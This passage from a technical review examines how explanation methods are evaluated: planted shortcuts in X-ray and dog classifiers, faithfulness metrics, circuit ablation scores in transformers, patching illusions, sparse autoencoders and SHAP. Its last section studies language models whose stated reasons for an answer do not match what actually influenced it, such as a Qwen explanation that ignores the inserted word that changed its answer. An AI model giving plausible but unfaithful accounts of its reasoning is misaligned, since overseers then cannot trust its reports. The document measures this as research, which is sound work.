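| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

The maps resemble the ideal map when the model uses the tag (first column), but also when it ignores the tag (second column). Some of that similarity may come from dark areas, since a map that marks only a small tag is dark almost everywhere. Guided Backpropagation has the highest score in both columns, which fits its tendency to highlight visible shapes whatever the model has learned. Its map of a tag is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the tag. None of the methods found the blur.

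Adebayo and colleagues also compared the two models' maps for X-rays without any tag, which is what an unsuspecting engineer would mostly see. The similarity was 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation and between 0.35 and 0.39 for the other three methods. They conclude that the maps would not alert anyone, but this doesn't follow for the other three methods. By their own rule of thumb, a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, so those maps did differ. A better argument is that the engineer has no normal copy of the model to compare with, and that maps from two normal models might differ just as much.

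They also tested two other kinds of explanation. TCAV measures how sensitive a class is to a concept the user defines with example images. Influence functions rank the training images by their effect on the model's error for a test image. Both could reveal the tag if the user thought to test for it. But TCAV scores for the medical concepts, such as the wrist, gave no sign of a problem.

### What 200 people made of the explanations

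Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They warned one group about possible shortcuts but not the other. The table gives the median answers on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
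|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the people who had both a warning and TCAV explanations rejected the spurious model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective without a warning. That is fair if an effective method must lead people to reject the model, but the explanations may have helped a little. Without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV explanations rated the spurious model one point below the normal one, while people who saw no explanation rated both the same.

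Finding an unknown shortcut is harder because the user has to look at the right image and then recognise the problem. If 1% of X-rays have a tag and the engineer inspects maps for 50 X-rays chosen at random, there is a 61% chance that none of those X-rays has a tag. She also has to request an explanation for the class associated with the tag. Even then, she may miss a blur, because a map that highlights the background doesn't show which property of the background matters.

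Someone who already suspects that a model relies on the tag hardly needs an attribution. She can paste the tag onto other X-rays and see whether the predictions change, as Adebayo and colleagues did to check their own models. Attribution methods would be most useful for finding shortcuts that nobody has thought of, but this study found the least evidence that the methods work in those cases.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the maps contain more information than people can see. For each planted shortcut, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models on simple pictures of shapes. They used maps from 70 of each to train a classifier to tell the two kinds apart, then tested it on maps from the rest. With Integrated Gradients, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on one dataset and at least 98.7% on another. On the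 second dataset, it succeeded even with pictures that had no shortcut and belonged to other classes.

This is good evidence that a shortcut leaves traces in maps where people see nothing. It doesn't solve the engineer's problem, because the classifier learned from 140 models that Cardozo and colleagues had already labelled as spurious or normal for that particular shortcut. An engineer would need to know about the shortcut already to train those models.

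They also criticised the use of SSIM. In their setup, maps of pure noise from the two kinds of model had a similarity of 0.996, while Adebayo and colleagues had found almost zero for random images. The constant C in the SSIM formula could explain the difference, because the formula gives a value near 1 when the noise is faint compared with C and near 0 when the noise is strong.

### Testing the measures of faithfulness

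The same idea can test the measures that researchers use to score explanations. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, define the diagnosticity of a measure F as

D(F) = P(F ranks u above v | u is more faithful than v)

where u and v are two explanations of the same output. A perfect measure has a diagnosticity of 100%. A measure that picks at random and never gives ties has 50%.

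Estimating this requires pairs in which u really is more faithful than v. Chan and colleagues took u from LIME, gradients, Integrated Gradients or a method that omits one word at a time, and gave v random scores. They acknowledge that u is very likely, but not guaranteed, to be more faithful. They used 8,000 pairs for each combination of three text datasets and two models, BERT and a convolutional network (CNN).

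| Measure | Diagnosticity, BERT (%) | Diagnosticity, CNN (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7 | 75.5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6 | 75.1 |
| Correlation of scores with confidence as words are added | 73.3 | 74.9 |
| Correlation of scores with confidence as words are removed | 66.9 | 71.0 |
| Share of words to remove before the label changes | 67.6 | 64.0 |
| Whether removing the top word changes the label | 8.1 | 10.5 |

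The last measure is better than its diagnosticity suggests. It can only be 0 or 1, and removing one word rarely changes the label, so most pairs tie at 0, and a tie counts as a failure. Suppose removing the top word changes the label for 10% of real explanations and 2% of random ones, independently. The measure then ranks the real explanation higher in 9.8% of pairs and lower in 1.8%. Its diagnosticity is 9.8%, although it is right in 84% of the pairs that aren't tied.

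Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency. However, telling a method's scores from random ones is easy, and doing so doesn't show that a measure can rank two serious methods. The test also assumes that the method's scores are more faithful than random ones. That is open to doubt, since several attribution methods did worse than a random ranking when Hooker and colleagues removed pixels and retrained. The method that omits one word at a time also uses nearly the same removal rule as comprehensiveness, so the two are likely to agree anyway.

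The figures also vary between studies. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) reports an average diagnosticity of only 39.4% for a normalised form of comprehensiveness, on partly different datasets, and 52.9% for its own softer version. Its measures still rank different attribution methods first.

### Editing what a model knows

Random scores don't work for explanations in words, because random text is not an explanation. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, create the pairs by editing the model's knowledge instead. For a question such as "Is Rihanna a singer?", they make one copy of the model treat her as a researcher and another treat her as a lawyer. Both copies should answer "No", but for different reasons. "She is a researcher" is then faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second. They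 call the resulting score causal diagnosticity.

The tests covered measures for explanations a model gives after its answer and for chains of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. CC-SHAP applies to both and compares the input words that matter for the answer with those that matter for the explanation. The other measures in the table alter the chain of thought by cutting it short, replacing it with dots, inserting mistakes or rewording it, then record how the model's confidence in its answer changes. The models were Qwen-2.5-7B (Q) and Gemma-2-9B (G).

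| Measure | Facts: Q | Facts: G | Analogies: Q | Analogies: G | Counting: Q | Counting: G | Several steps: Q | Several steps: G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP, after the answer | 0.554 | 0.540 | 0.345 | 0.898 | 0.551 | 0.466 | 0.475 | 0.560 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.559 | 0.598 | 0.318 | 0.939 | 0.539 | 0.506 | 0.490 | 0.540 |
| Cutting short | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.501 | 0.300 | 0.468 | 0.286 | 0.490 | 0.465 |
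| Dots | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.554 | 0.551 | 0.432 | 0.266 | 0.515 | 0.470 |
| Mistakes | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.580 | 0.599 | 0.579 | 0.417 | 0.440 | 0.550 |
| Rewording | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.561 | 0.509 | 0.609 | 0.581 | 0.510 | 0.535 |

Most of these values are close to 0.5, and some measures depend heavily on the model. Replacing the chain of thought with dots identifies the faithful explanation 82% of the time for Qwen on simple facts, but only 28% for Gemma. Rewording exceeds 0.5 for every model and task in Zaman and Srivastava's results, although they write that no measure does. Only five of its eight values are significantly above 0.5. Tests with Qwen models of up to 72 billion parameters showed no consistent improvement with size.

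Two other measures scored almost zero. Simulatability, which measures whether an explanation helps another model predict the answer, scored between 0.005 and 0.077. The other measure inserts a random word into the question and counts the explanation as unfaithful if the answer changes and the explanation doesn't mention the word. It scored exactly 0 every time. Ties are again the likely cause, because two explanations written in advance would both omit the random word and get the same verdict. Zaman and Srivastava found that replacing yes-or-no verdicts with changes in confidence raised the scores of the four chain-of-thought tests by 0.28 to 0.82. Part of that gain must come from having fewer ties.

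The scores also depend on whether the edits worked. Zaman and Srivastava checked this by testing whether the supposedly faithful explanation was more predictable to the edited model than the other one. It nearly always was for simple facts, but less than half of the time for analogies, which used edited capital cities. The labels "faithful" and "unfaithful" may therefore be wrong for many of the analogies, so CC-SHAP's score of 0.939 on them means little. Even passing this check is weak evidence that an edit worked, because the main experiments made the edits by putting the new fact in the prompt. An explanation that repeats the prompt is more predictable whether or not the model used the fact to answer.

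### Hand-built networks and synthetic birds

A designer who sets a model's weights by hand knows what the model does without inferring it from accuracy. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) provides small networks of this kind, each built to show one type of behaviour, with matching data. In one network, some features add the same amount to every class's score and so have no effect on the predicted probabilities. In another, one feature cancels the effect of a second. The tests have also helped find software errors. Lee and colleagues discovered a discrepancy in how a popular library implements one of the attribution methods.

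Even when the whole model is known, the correct scores depend on the question being asked. The benchmark includes networks that compute AND and OR, and it measures a method's error as the distance from a fixed set of scores. But for OR at (1, 1), (0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) are both correct, for different questions. Another test requires a non-zero score for a heart rate of 0, which clearly matters to a diagnosis. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 must score it 0, as it does a black pixel. This shows that the baseline was a poor choice for the question, not that the method computed its own quantity incorrectly.

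Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, get their correct answers from a trained model's behaviour. They build on FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-drawn birds made of separate parts, and extend the approach to black-and-white images, tables and time series. The true importance of part j is

gⱼ = f(x) − f(x without part j)

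The program can redraw the bird without its wings, so removing them leaves no grey hole. The model doesn't have to learn any particular rule, because g records whatever it did learn. They tested nine methods and report significant limitations. But the formula is the removal score from the AND and OR examples, so the benchmark would penalise a Shapley method for splitting the credit between a beak and wings when either is enough to identify the species.

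*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, counts a synthetic dataset as a test of faithfulness only if the data allow exactly one rationale. The dog and bird pictures that Zhou and colleagues criticised fail this condition.

### From planted features to natural ones

An attribution method's success at finding a watermark is poor evidence that it will find signs of arthritis in a knee, especially since results already differ so much between a tag and a blur. A watermark has a fixed place and is either present or absent, while signs of arthritis may be spread over the joint, vary in degree and overlap with signs of age. Results also vary for text. Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol by Bastings and colleagues, who planted words as shortcuts and checked whether attribution methods ranked them near the top. According to Adebayo and colleagues, the result depended on the task,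 the shortcut and the dataset.

Developers can also tune a method to a benchmark. A program that highlights any text printed on an X-ray would find every planted tag without using the model. The best protection is to run the method on a normal model too, as Adebayo and colleagues did, and count only the difference between the two scores. On hand X-rays, Guided Backpropagation scores 0.81 and Integrated Gradients 0.67, but subtracting their scores on the normal model leaves them nearly equal, at 0.20 and 0.21.

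A failed test is still informative. Zhou and colleagues compare their experiments to unit tests, which a program should pass before anyone relies on it. If a method misses a feature that is easy to see and provides all of the model's accuracy, there is little reason to expect it to find a subtle one. This argument is convincing for attention, which barely distinguished the articles from other words, but less so for SHAP, because nobody knows how far below 100% the correct score lies. A planted test can also be harder than a natural case, for instance when the only evidence for a label is a missing watermark.

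Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an explanation method before using it on a real model, by training another model that is guaranteed to use a known feature and checking whether the method shows that feature. A hospital could plant a faint tag in its own X-rays, train one model with the tag and another without it for comparison, and give the attribution maps to a radiologist who has not been told what to look for.

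## Attributions to parts inside a language model

Attribution methods can also score the internal parts that carry out a model's computation, instead of words or pixels. These scores can mislead even though they seem more direct, because an internal number can be used in a calculation and still be a poor guide to what caused the output.

### Attention weights

The beer-review networks used attention weights to calculate the label, but those weights hardly singled out the articles that determined it. Jain and Wallace had already found, in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), that very different attention weights could often give nearly the same prediction. Suppose a text has three words whose representations are worth 2, 2 and −1 to the classifier. Weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 give an output of 1.1, and so do weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, although the largest weight is now on the second word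 instead of the first.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that an alternative set of weights does not refute an explanation. The network produced only one of the two sets, and Jain and Wallace had altered the weights for individual texts without retraining the network that produces them. Wiegreffe and Pinter are right about refutation, but their reply doesn't show that the output depended on the first word's weight of 0.6. In the example, the output was the same however the network divided 0.7 between the first two words.

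### How a circuit gets its score

Researchers can test whether a part of a language model matters by changing it and watching the output. Most language models are transformers, built from attention heads, which move information between words, and MLP blocks, which process the information at each word. A circuit is a small set of these parts, or the connections between them, that supposedly produces a particular behaviour. In a much-studied example, GPT-2 has to continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". The usual measure, m, is the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its score for "John".

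The standard test ablates everything outside the circuit. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, give the usual score:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

M is the full model, C is the circuit alone, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. A score of 1 means the circuit reproduces the full model's average result. To measure completeness, researchers ablate the circuit instead and replace m(C) with the result for the remaining parts. This score should be 0.

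A circuit can get perfect scores for both faithfulness and completeness and still leave out parts that matter. Suppose an output of 4 is the sum of three contributions, 4, +2 and −2, and ablating a part sets its contribution to 0. A circuit that contains only the first part has a faithfulness of 4/4 = 1. The other two parts add up to 0, so the completeness score is 0/4 = 0, which is also perfect. But ablating the second part alone would halve the output, and ablating the third alone would raise it to 6. When contributions add up like this, the two scores always sum to 1, so the second test provides no new information.

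A circuit that leaves out only the −2 part scores 6/4 = 1.5. Something like this seems to have happened in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), which studies sentences that readers tend to misinterpret at first. One of its circuits has a faithfulness of 3.48. According to the paper, this is probably because the circuit lacks many important features with a negative effect, which push the model towards the wrong interpretation.

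Scores above 1 are common enough that *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) caps them at 1 before averaging over circuits of different sizes. The cap stops a score above 1 from offsetting a low score at another size. But it also gives a score of 1 to the circuit that scored 1.5, even though that circuit's output is wrong by half. Measuring the distance from 1 would penalise that circuit, but not the one whose omitted parts cancel out.

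Errors can also cancel across inputs. If the full model outputs 4 on every sentence, and a circuit outputs 8 on half of the sentences and 0 on the rest, the circuit's average output is still 4 and its faithfulness is 1. Comparing the outputs sentence by sentence would reveal the errors.

### The choice of ablation

Ablating a part, like deleting a pixel, requires a replacement value. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists the common choices. Zero ablation replaces a part's activation (the numbers it passes on) with zeros. Mean ablation uses the part's average activation over a set of texts. Resample ablation, also called activation patching, uses the activation from another input, such as the same sentence with three unrelated names. A tester can also add random noise to the model's representation of the words.

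These choices remove different things. Mean ablation removes only what varies across the texts. Suppose the three parts in the example contribute 0, +2 and 0 on average over a broad set of texts. Mean ablation then leaves the second part's average contribution of +2 in place, so m(∅) rises from 0 to 2.

| Parts in the circuit | Faithfulness, zero ablation | Faithfulness, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
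| 4 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 and +2 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 4 and −2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| All three | 1.0 | 1.0 |

For the same model and input, someone who uses zero ablation would conclude that the first part is enough, while someone who uses mean ablation would add the third. More generally, Miller and colleagues say that the task a circuit has to perform depends on the ablation used to test it.

The replacement value is one of six choices on their list. The tester also decides how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate whole parts or single connections, at which words to do so, whether to damage a normal run or repair a damaged one, and whether to ablate the circuit or everything except the circuit. The choice between damage and repair affects where information can travel. In a repair, we run the model on the sentence with unrelated names and restore only the circuit's original activations, so information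 about John and Mary can leak out of the circuit through connections that do not belong to it. If we instead run the original sentence and replace everything outside the circuit, that information can travel only through the circuit.

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices. They tested several published circuits, including the one for John and Mary, and found that seemingly minor changes in the method could greatly change the faithfulness scores. A score therefore means little without a description of the ablation.

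Zero ablation and noise can also put a model into internal states it never reaches in normal use. Grey patches in photographs cause the same problem. Training on masked text prepares a model for missing words, but not for missing activations.

### Mean ablation and causal scrubbing

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used mean ablation for an unusually detailed set of circuits. They trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest set of neurons and channels that could still do the task with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary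 models of similar ability. The circuit that closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

Gao and colleagues preferred mean ablation to patching because patching from a matched prompt misses anything the two prompts share. In one task, the model must track whether a variable holds a set or a string. The paired prompts differ in the variable's type but use the same variable name. Patching therefore leaves the name intact everywhere, and the test misses the part of the model that copies the name to where the model uses it. Gao and colleagues found that patching made good scores easier to get but led to less satisfying circuits.

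They would have liked to meet a stricter standard, causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022. It makes two demands:

- If an explanation treats two values of a node as having the same meaning, swapping one for the other must not affect performance.
- If an explanation treats a node as irrelevant, the node must be able to take any value that it had on the training texts without affecting performance.

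Mean ablation tests only one value for each irrelevant node. If a node is always either +3 or −3 and averages 0, the circuit might work when the node is set to 0 but fail at +3. Gao and colleagues report that their circuits meet the first demand for only some tasks, and that the second was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

They defend mean ablation on the grounds that unnatural activations should usually hurt a circuit's performance, so the test is more likely to underrate a circuit than to overrate it. This is reasonable for parts that help with the task. But their search rewards low task loss, not agreement with the full model, and leaving out a part that hurts the task lowers the loss. In the example with 4, +2 and −2, the search would drop the −2 part. They also rescale and shift each circuit's final output to improve the fit, which could hide the resulting excess. They say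 it is unclear whether this step is principled.

Correctly predicting a new kind of error is better evidence for a circuit than passing an ablation test. The circuit that counts nested brackets averages a signal for open brackets over the whole text, so a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The model made this mistake with nothing ablated, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. A circuit with important parts missing could still have passed the ablation test, but it would have been less likely to predict this mistake.

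Nobody can apply this approach directly to the largest models, because weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability.

### Different circuits for the same behaviour

A circuit that passes a strict test may not be the only one that does. Suppose a model has two routes to the right answer and either is enough, as in the OR function. An algorithm that removes connections one at a time can remove whichever route it tries first with no effect, but must then keep the other. The order of removal therefore determines which circuit it returns, even though both circuits score 1.

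In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) looked for this in five models from Pythia, a public series of language models. The five ranged from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy from earlier in a sequence, so that after A B C D … A B C they should produce D. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a control set sampled by natural frequency. They then used ACDC, a pruning algorithm that drops a connection if replacing its activation hardly changes the output. They ran it three times for each model and word set, which gave 75 circuits.

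Circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than those from different bands, which made them look specialised. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared 38.5% of their combined connections on average, compared with 36.6% for two from different bands. Despite the low overlap, a circuit from one run did about as well on the test data of another run for the same band.

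Makou and colleagues then started from a shared core, the connections that appeared in all five conditions, and added those that appeared in only one. In the largest model, these supposedly specialised connections raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own band and by 73 points on the others. In every model except the smallest, which could barely do the task, connections that appeared in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the shared core and a full circuit. The researchers call the apparent difference phantom specialisation.

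They also checked that their method could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by direct ablation that six of the models used different parts for the two rules. The method detected this difference. Without this control, their failure to find specialisation would have been much less informative.

Some of the evidence does not fully fit the paper's title, because the circuits in the largest model are not fully interchangeable. Circuits found with rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on more common words, but circuits found with common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits, and they may be right, since the pattern did not appear in a second task.

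They also argue that the small remaining advantage on a connection's own band comes from resample ablation, because it disappears under zero ablation. But in the three largest models, zero ablation left almost no accuracy to compare. Under mean ablation, the advantage in those models was larger, at 5 to 7 percentage points instead of 2 to 3, but it was not statistically significant.

A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on which connections the test keeps intact. If a circuit contains one of the ten connections that leave an attention head, many studies keep all ten. Under this looser rule, the shared core's accuracy in the largest model rose from about 12% to about 97%, which is the basis for the paper's warning that common practice can inflate accuracy by up to 85 points. That figure applies to the incomplete core. The full circuits in that model already reached 88% under the strict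 rule, so the looser rule could add at most 12 points.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply applies to circuits too. A second circuit does not refute the first, because both may be enough for the task, but it does refute the claim that the first is the only one. So a researcher who finds different circuits for two kinds of input has not yet shown that the model handles them differently. Running the search several times and testing each circuit on the other kind of input would help determine whether it does.

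### When patching creates the effect

Researchers also patch only part of an activation. An activation is a list of numbers, or a point in a space with many dimensions, and a concept such as "the answer is Mary" may correspond to one direction in that space. If replacing only the component along that direction changes the answer, the model may use that direction to represent the concept, but the change doesn't prove that it does.

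*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how such attributions can go wrong. For example, an activation might consist of two numbers, (a, b). The first is 1 when the answer is "Mary" and −1 when it is "John", but no later layer reads it. Later layers do read b, but b is 0 on every normal input, so the model must get its answer from somewhere else.

If we take a "Mary" sentence and patch in the whole activation from a "John" sentence, (1, 0) becomes (−1, 0). The output stays the same, as it should. Now patch only along a direction u of length 1. With h for the original activation and h′ for the one from the other sentence, the result is

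h + u × (u · (h′ − h))

For the diagonal direction u = (1, 1)/√2, this turns (1, 0) into (0, −1). Now b is −1, which never happens normally, and the output changes. The patch has used information from a number that doesn't affect the output to change one that is normally inactive. The diagonal is also the direction with the largest effect on b, so a search for the most effective direction would pick it.

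Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because it also covers explanations that most researchers would find intuitive and desirable. They argued that the illusions reported in real models were artefacts of how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the directions. The example above still shows that a change in the output does not prove that a direction has a role in normal use, but the reply gives reasons to doubt that this misleads people in practice as often as the original paper suggested.

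Patching the whole activation avoids this problem but reveals less about what is inside it. Makou and colleagues swapped whole activations between frequency bands at the position where the model makes its prediction. In all but the smallest model, the output followed the swapped activation at least 94% of the time. One would expect this if that activation already contained the answer, however the earlier layers had computed it.

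### Sparse features in random transformers

A sparse autoencoder offers another way to look for meaningful directions. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers often find that a feature responds to something recognisable, such as a topic or a kind of punctuation. Because there may be tens of thousands of features, they use a language model to label them. It reads texts in which a feature is active and writes a description, and a language model then uses that description to predict where else the feature is active. The more accurate the predictions, the more interpretable the feature is supposed to be.

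In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the idea behind the weight-randomisation tests on images to language models. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. Some copies had the weights from before training. For others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, with or without keeping the original word representations. As another control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of every word.

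The noise control scored close to chance, but in many settings the random models scored about as well as the trained one. The gap between trained and random models was clearer for the smallest models, while the curves overlapped for the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The result for small models agrees with earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, who found that such scores could distinguish a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

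A network with random weights may preserve patterns already in the text. For example, it gives every occurrence of "Tuesday" the same starting representation, and a feature that responds only to "Tuesday" is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues accept that a sparse autoencoder might faithfully describe this simple computation, much as Yona and Greenfeld argued about maps of untrained digit networks. In that case, a good score is accurate but does not show that the feature reflects anything the model learned.

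They therefore added a measure of how widely each feature spreads its activity over different words:

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the feature's total activity that falls on word t. A feature that responds to one word has H = 0, and one that responds equally to eight words has H = 3 bits. In the trained models, H rose in later layers, as one would expect if the features became more abstract. In the random models it tended to stay lower, so their features mostly responded to one or a few words.

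A high H does not indicate quality by itself, because the noise control also had consistently high values. The two measures work better together, because the descriptions fail on the noise control and H helps separate the trained model from the random ones.

### SHAP scores for sparse features

An interpretable feature may still have no effect on the model's output. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) tested whether SHAP could find the features that do affect it. The study used GPT-2 Small, a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features at one layer, and sentences from film reviews. Xie and Al-Moubayed trained two probes, small classifiers that predict from the features whether a review is positive, one linear and one a neural network. They then used SHAP to attribute each probe's output to the features.

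Then they steered GPT-2 by increasing one feature at a time by a set amount, and measured the change in GPT-2's score for "wonderful" minus its score for "awful". The table shows rank correlations between the attributions and these changes, across the 116 features that the linear probe used and that were active often enough. The first column of figures ignores signs and the second includes them.

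| Probe | Attribution | Size of the effect | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Linear | Probe weight | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Neural network | Integrated Gradients | 0.278 | −0.046 |

SHAP weakly predicted the size of an effect but did not reliably predict its direction. The only statistically significant correlation for direction was for the linear probe's plain weights. SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input agreed with one another much better on the neural network, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. Agreement between methods is therefore poor evidence that they have identified the causes of an output.

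The result for direction is less damaging to SHAP than it looks. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged each feature's scores over 2,000 sentences, which for a linear probe gives

weight × (average over the 2,000 sentences − average over 100 background sentences)

Both samples come from random parts of the same dataset, so the difference in brackets should be close to zero, with a sign that depends largely on chance. That alone could explain why the averaged scores failed to predict direction while the plain weights succeeded. Even a score for a single sentence compares the feature's value with its average, while steering experiments measure the effect of increasing it.

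Scores for individual sentences, counting only active features, predicted the direction of an ablation's effect better than the averaged scores did. But the correlations were only 0.144 for the linear probe and 0.094 for the neural network, and much of the improvement was due to how poorly the averaged scores did, with negative correlations of −0.311 and −0.438.

Another possible cause of the weak results is that the attributions explain the probe, while steering measures GPT-2. A probe can use information that is present at a layer even if GPT-2 does nothing with it. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this mismatch because people usually want to learn about the language model. The experiment therefore tests the probe and SHAP together, and either could cause a low correlation.

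They also edited sentences so that they knew where the change in sentiment came from. When they added a positive or negative clause, SHAP ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one 79% of the time. When they deleted the word that carried the sentiment, the figure was only 52%, hardly better than chance. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features.

The baseline may also contribute. Suppose a feature has a weight of 1 and is active at a strength of 3 in 5% of sentences, so its average is 0.15. Its SHAP score is 2.85 after an edit switches it on, but −0.15 after an edit switches it off, the same as in any other sentence where it is inactive. SHAP compares the edited sentence with an average sentence, so the score doesn't depend on whether the feature was active before the edit.

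The study covers one small model, one layer and one task, and none of the correlations from smaller random samples of 20 features remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. A correlation of 0.26 to 0.28 would also help only modestly in choosing which features to steer. If the scores and effects roughly follow a joint normal distribution, a feature in the top half by SHAP has about a 59% chance of being in the top half by actual effect, compared with 50% for a feature picked at random.

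## Language models that state what influenced them

Users can also ask a language model which parts of its input affected its answer and get a reply in ordinary sentences, without running SHAP or looking at the model's activations. But the model generates this reply the same way it generates any other text, and training favours text that people find sensible. The reply can therefore be plausible without being faithful. Researchers check it by changing the input and seeing whether the answer changes.

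### A word that changes the answer

Atanasova and colleagues introduced the counterfactual test in 2023. A tester inserts a random adjective or adverb into the input and runs the model again. If the inserted word changes the predicted class and the new explanation doesn't mention it, the explanation counts as unfaithful.

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Qwen2.5-72B had to decide whether a text implied that an older man was outdoors. The text described him sweeping the ground while someone else entered a building. The model first answered, with 99.8% confidence, that the text did not show whether he was outdoors. When "building" was changed to "greyish building", the model gave a 93.8% probability that he was outdoors and explained that sweeping the ground implied this. He was also sweeping in the original text, so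 the explanation does not account for the change in the model's answer.

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) object that removing a comma can change a language model's output. If almost any extra word would have changed the answer, then "greyish" was not a reason in the usual sense. Inserting several other words in the same place would show whether "greyish" had an effect that most words don't.

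Let I be 1 if the inserted word changes the predicted class and 0 if not, and let E be 1 if the explanation mentions the word and 0 if not. The test's score is the probability that E = 1, given that I = 1. Siegel and colleagues prove that a useless explanation can get a perfect score:

1. Take a classifier that picks classes at random, so that its answer often changes after an insertion.
2. As its explanation, repeat the whole input word for word.
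3. The explanation then always mentions the inserted word, so E = 1 every time and the score is 1.
4. Since E never varies, it is independent of I, and the explanation gives no information about which words mattered.

The random classifier is only there to make some answers change. The same trick works for any classifier whose answer sometimes changes.

The repair is to count the insertions that changed nothing as well. Let h be the share of influential words that the explanations mention, and m the share of words without influence that they mention. Repeating the input makes both equal to 1. Siegel and colleagues propose the correlation between E and I, which they call the phi-CCT:

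φ = √k × (h − m) / √((hk + m) × ((1 − h)k + 1 − m))

Here k is the number of insertions that changed the answer divided by the number that did not. If mentions carry no information, h equals m and the correlation is 0. (For a model that always repeats everything, the formula gives 0/0.)

The correlation is also biased toward short explanations, because randomly inserted words rarely matter. On one dataset, only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen's answer. Suppose long explanations mention 90% of the influential words and 30% of the others, while short ones mention 40% and 2%. At a rate of 1.4%, the long explanations score 0.15 and the short ones 0.28. If half of the insertions changed the answer, the long explanations would score higher, at 0.61 compared with 0.47.

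Siegel and colleagues therefore add a second measure, F-AUROC. They ask for explanations of different lengths, plot h against m for each length, and take the area under the outer boundary of the points. The area is 0.5 if mentions carry no information and 1 if they are perfect, no matter how rare the influential words are. A model that could produce both styles in the example would score 0.85.

Across 75 models, the larger ones in each family generally did better. Siegel and colleagues caution that this may be because capable models solve common-sense tasks much as people do, so an explanation that merely imitates a person's would often be right. Their check for mentions detects only the word itself, so "greyish is irrelevant here" would count as a mention.

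### Taking a suggestion away

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, remove information instead of inserting it. Each prompt contains a quiz question and a suggestion such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure." The model must end its reply with a line that starts "RELIED ON" and names any supplied information that the answer depends on, or "none". To find out whether the suggestion mattered, they ask the question four more times without it:

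- The suggestion is influential if the model answers X with it and at most once in the four runs without it.
- It is non-influential if the model doesn't answer X with it, or answers X at least three times without it.
- If the model answers X exactly twice without it, they leave the case out.

The line makes an omission when it fails to name a suggestion that influenced the model, and a false attribution when it names one that didn't. Balanced accuracy is 1 minus the average of the two error rates. A model that always names the suggestion scores 0.5, the same as one that never does.

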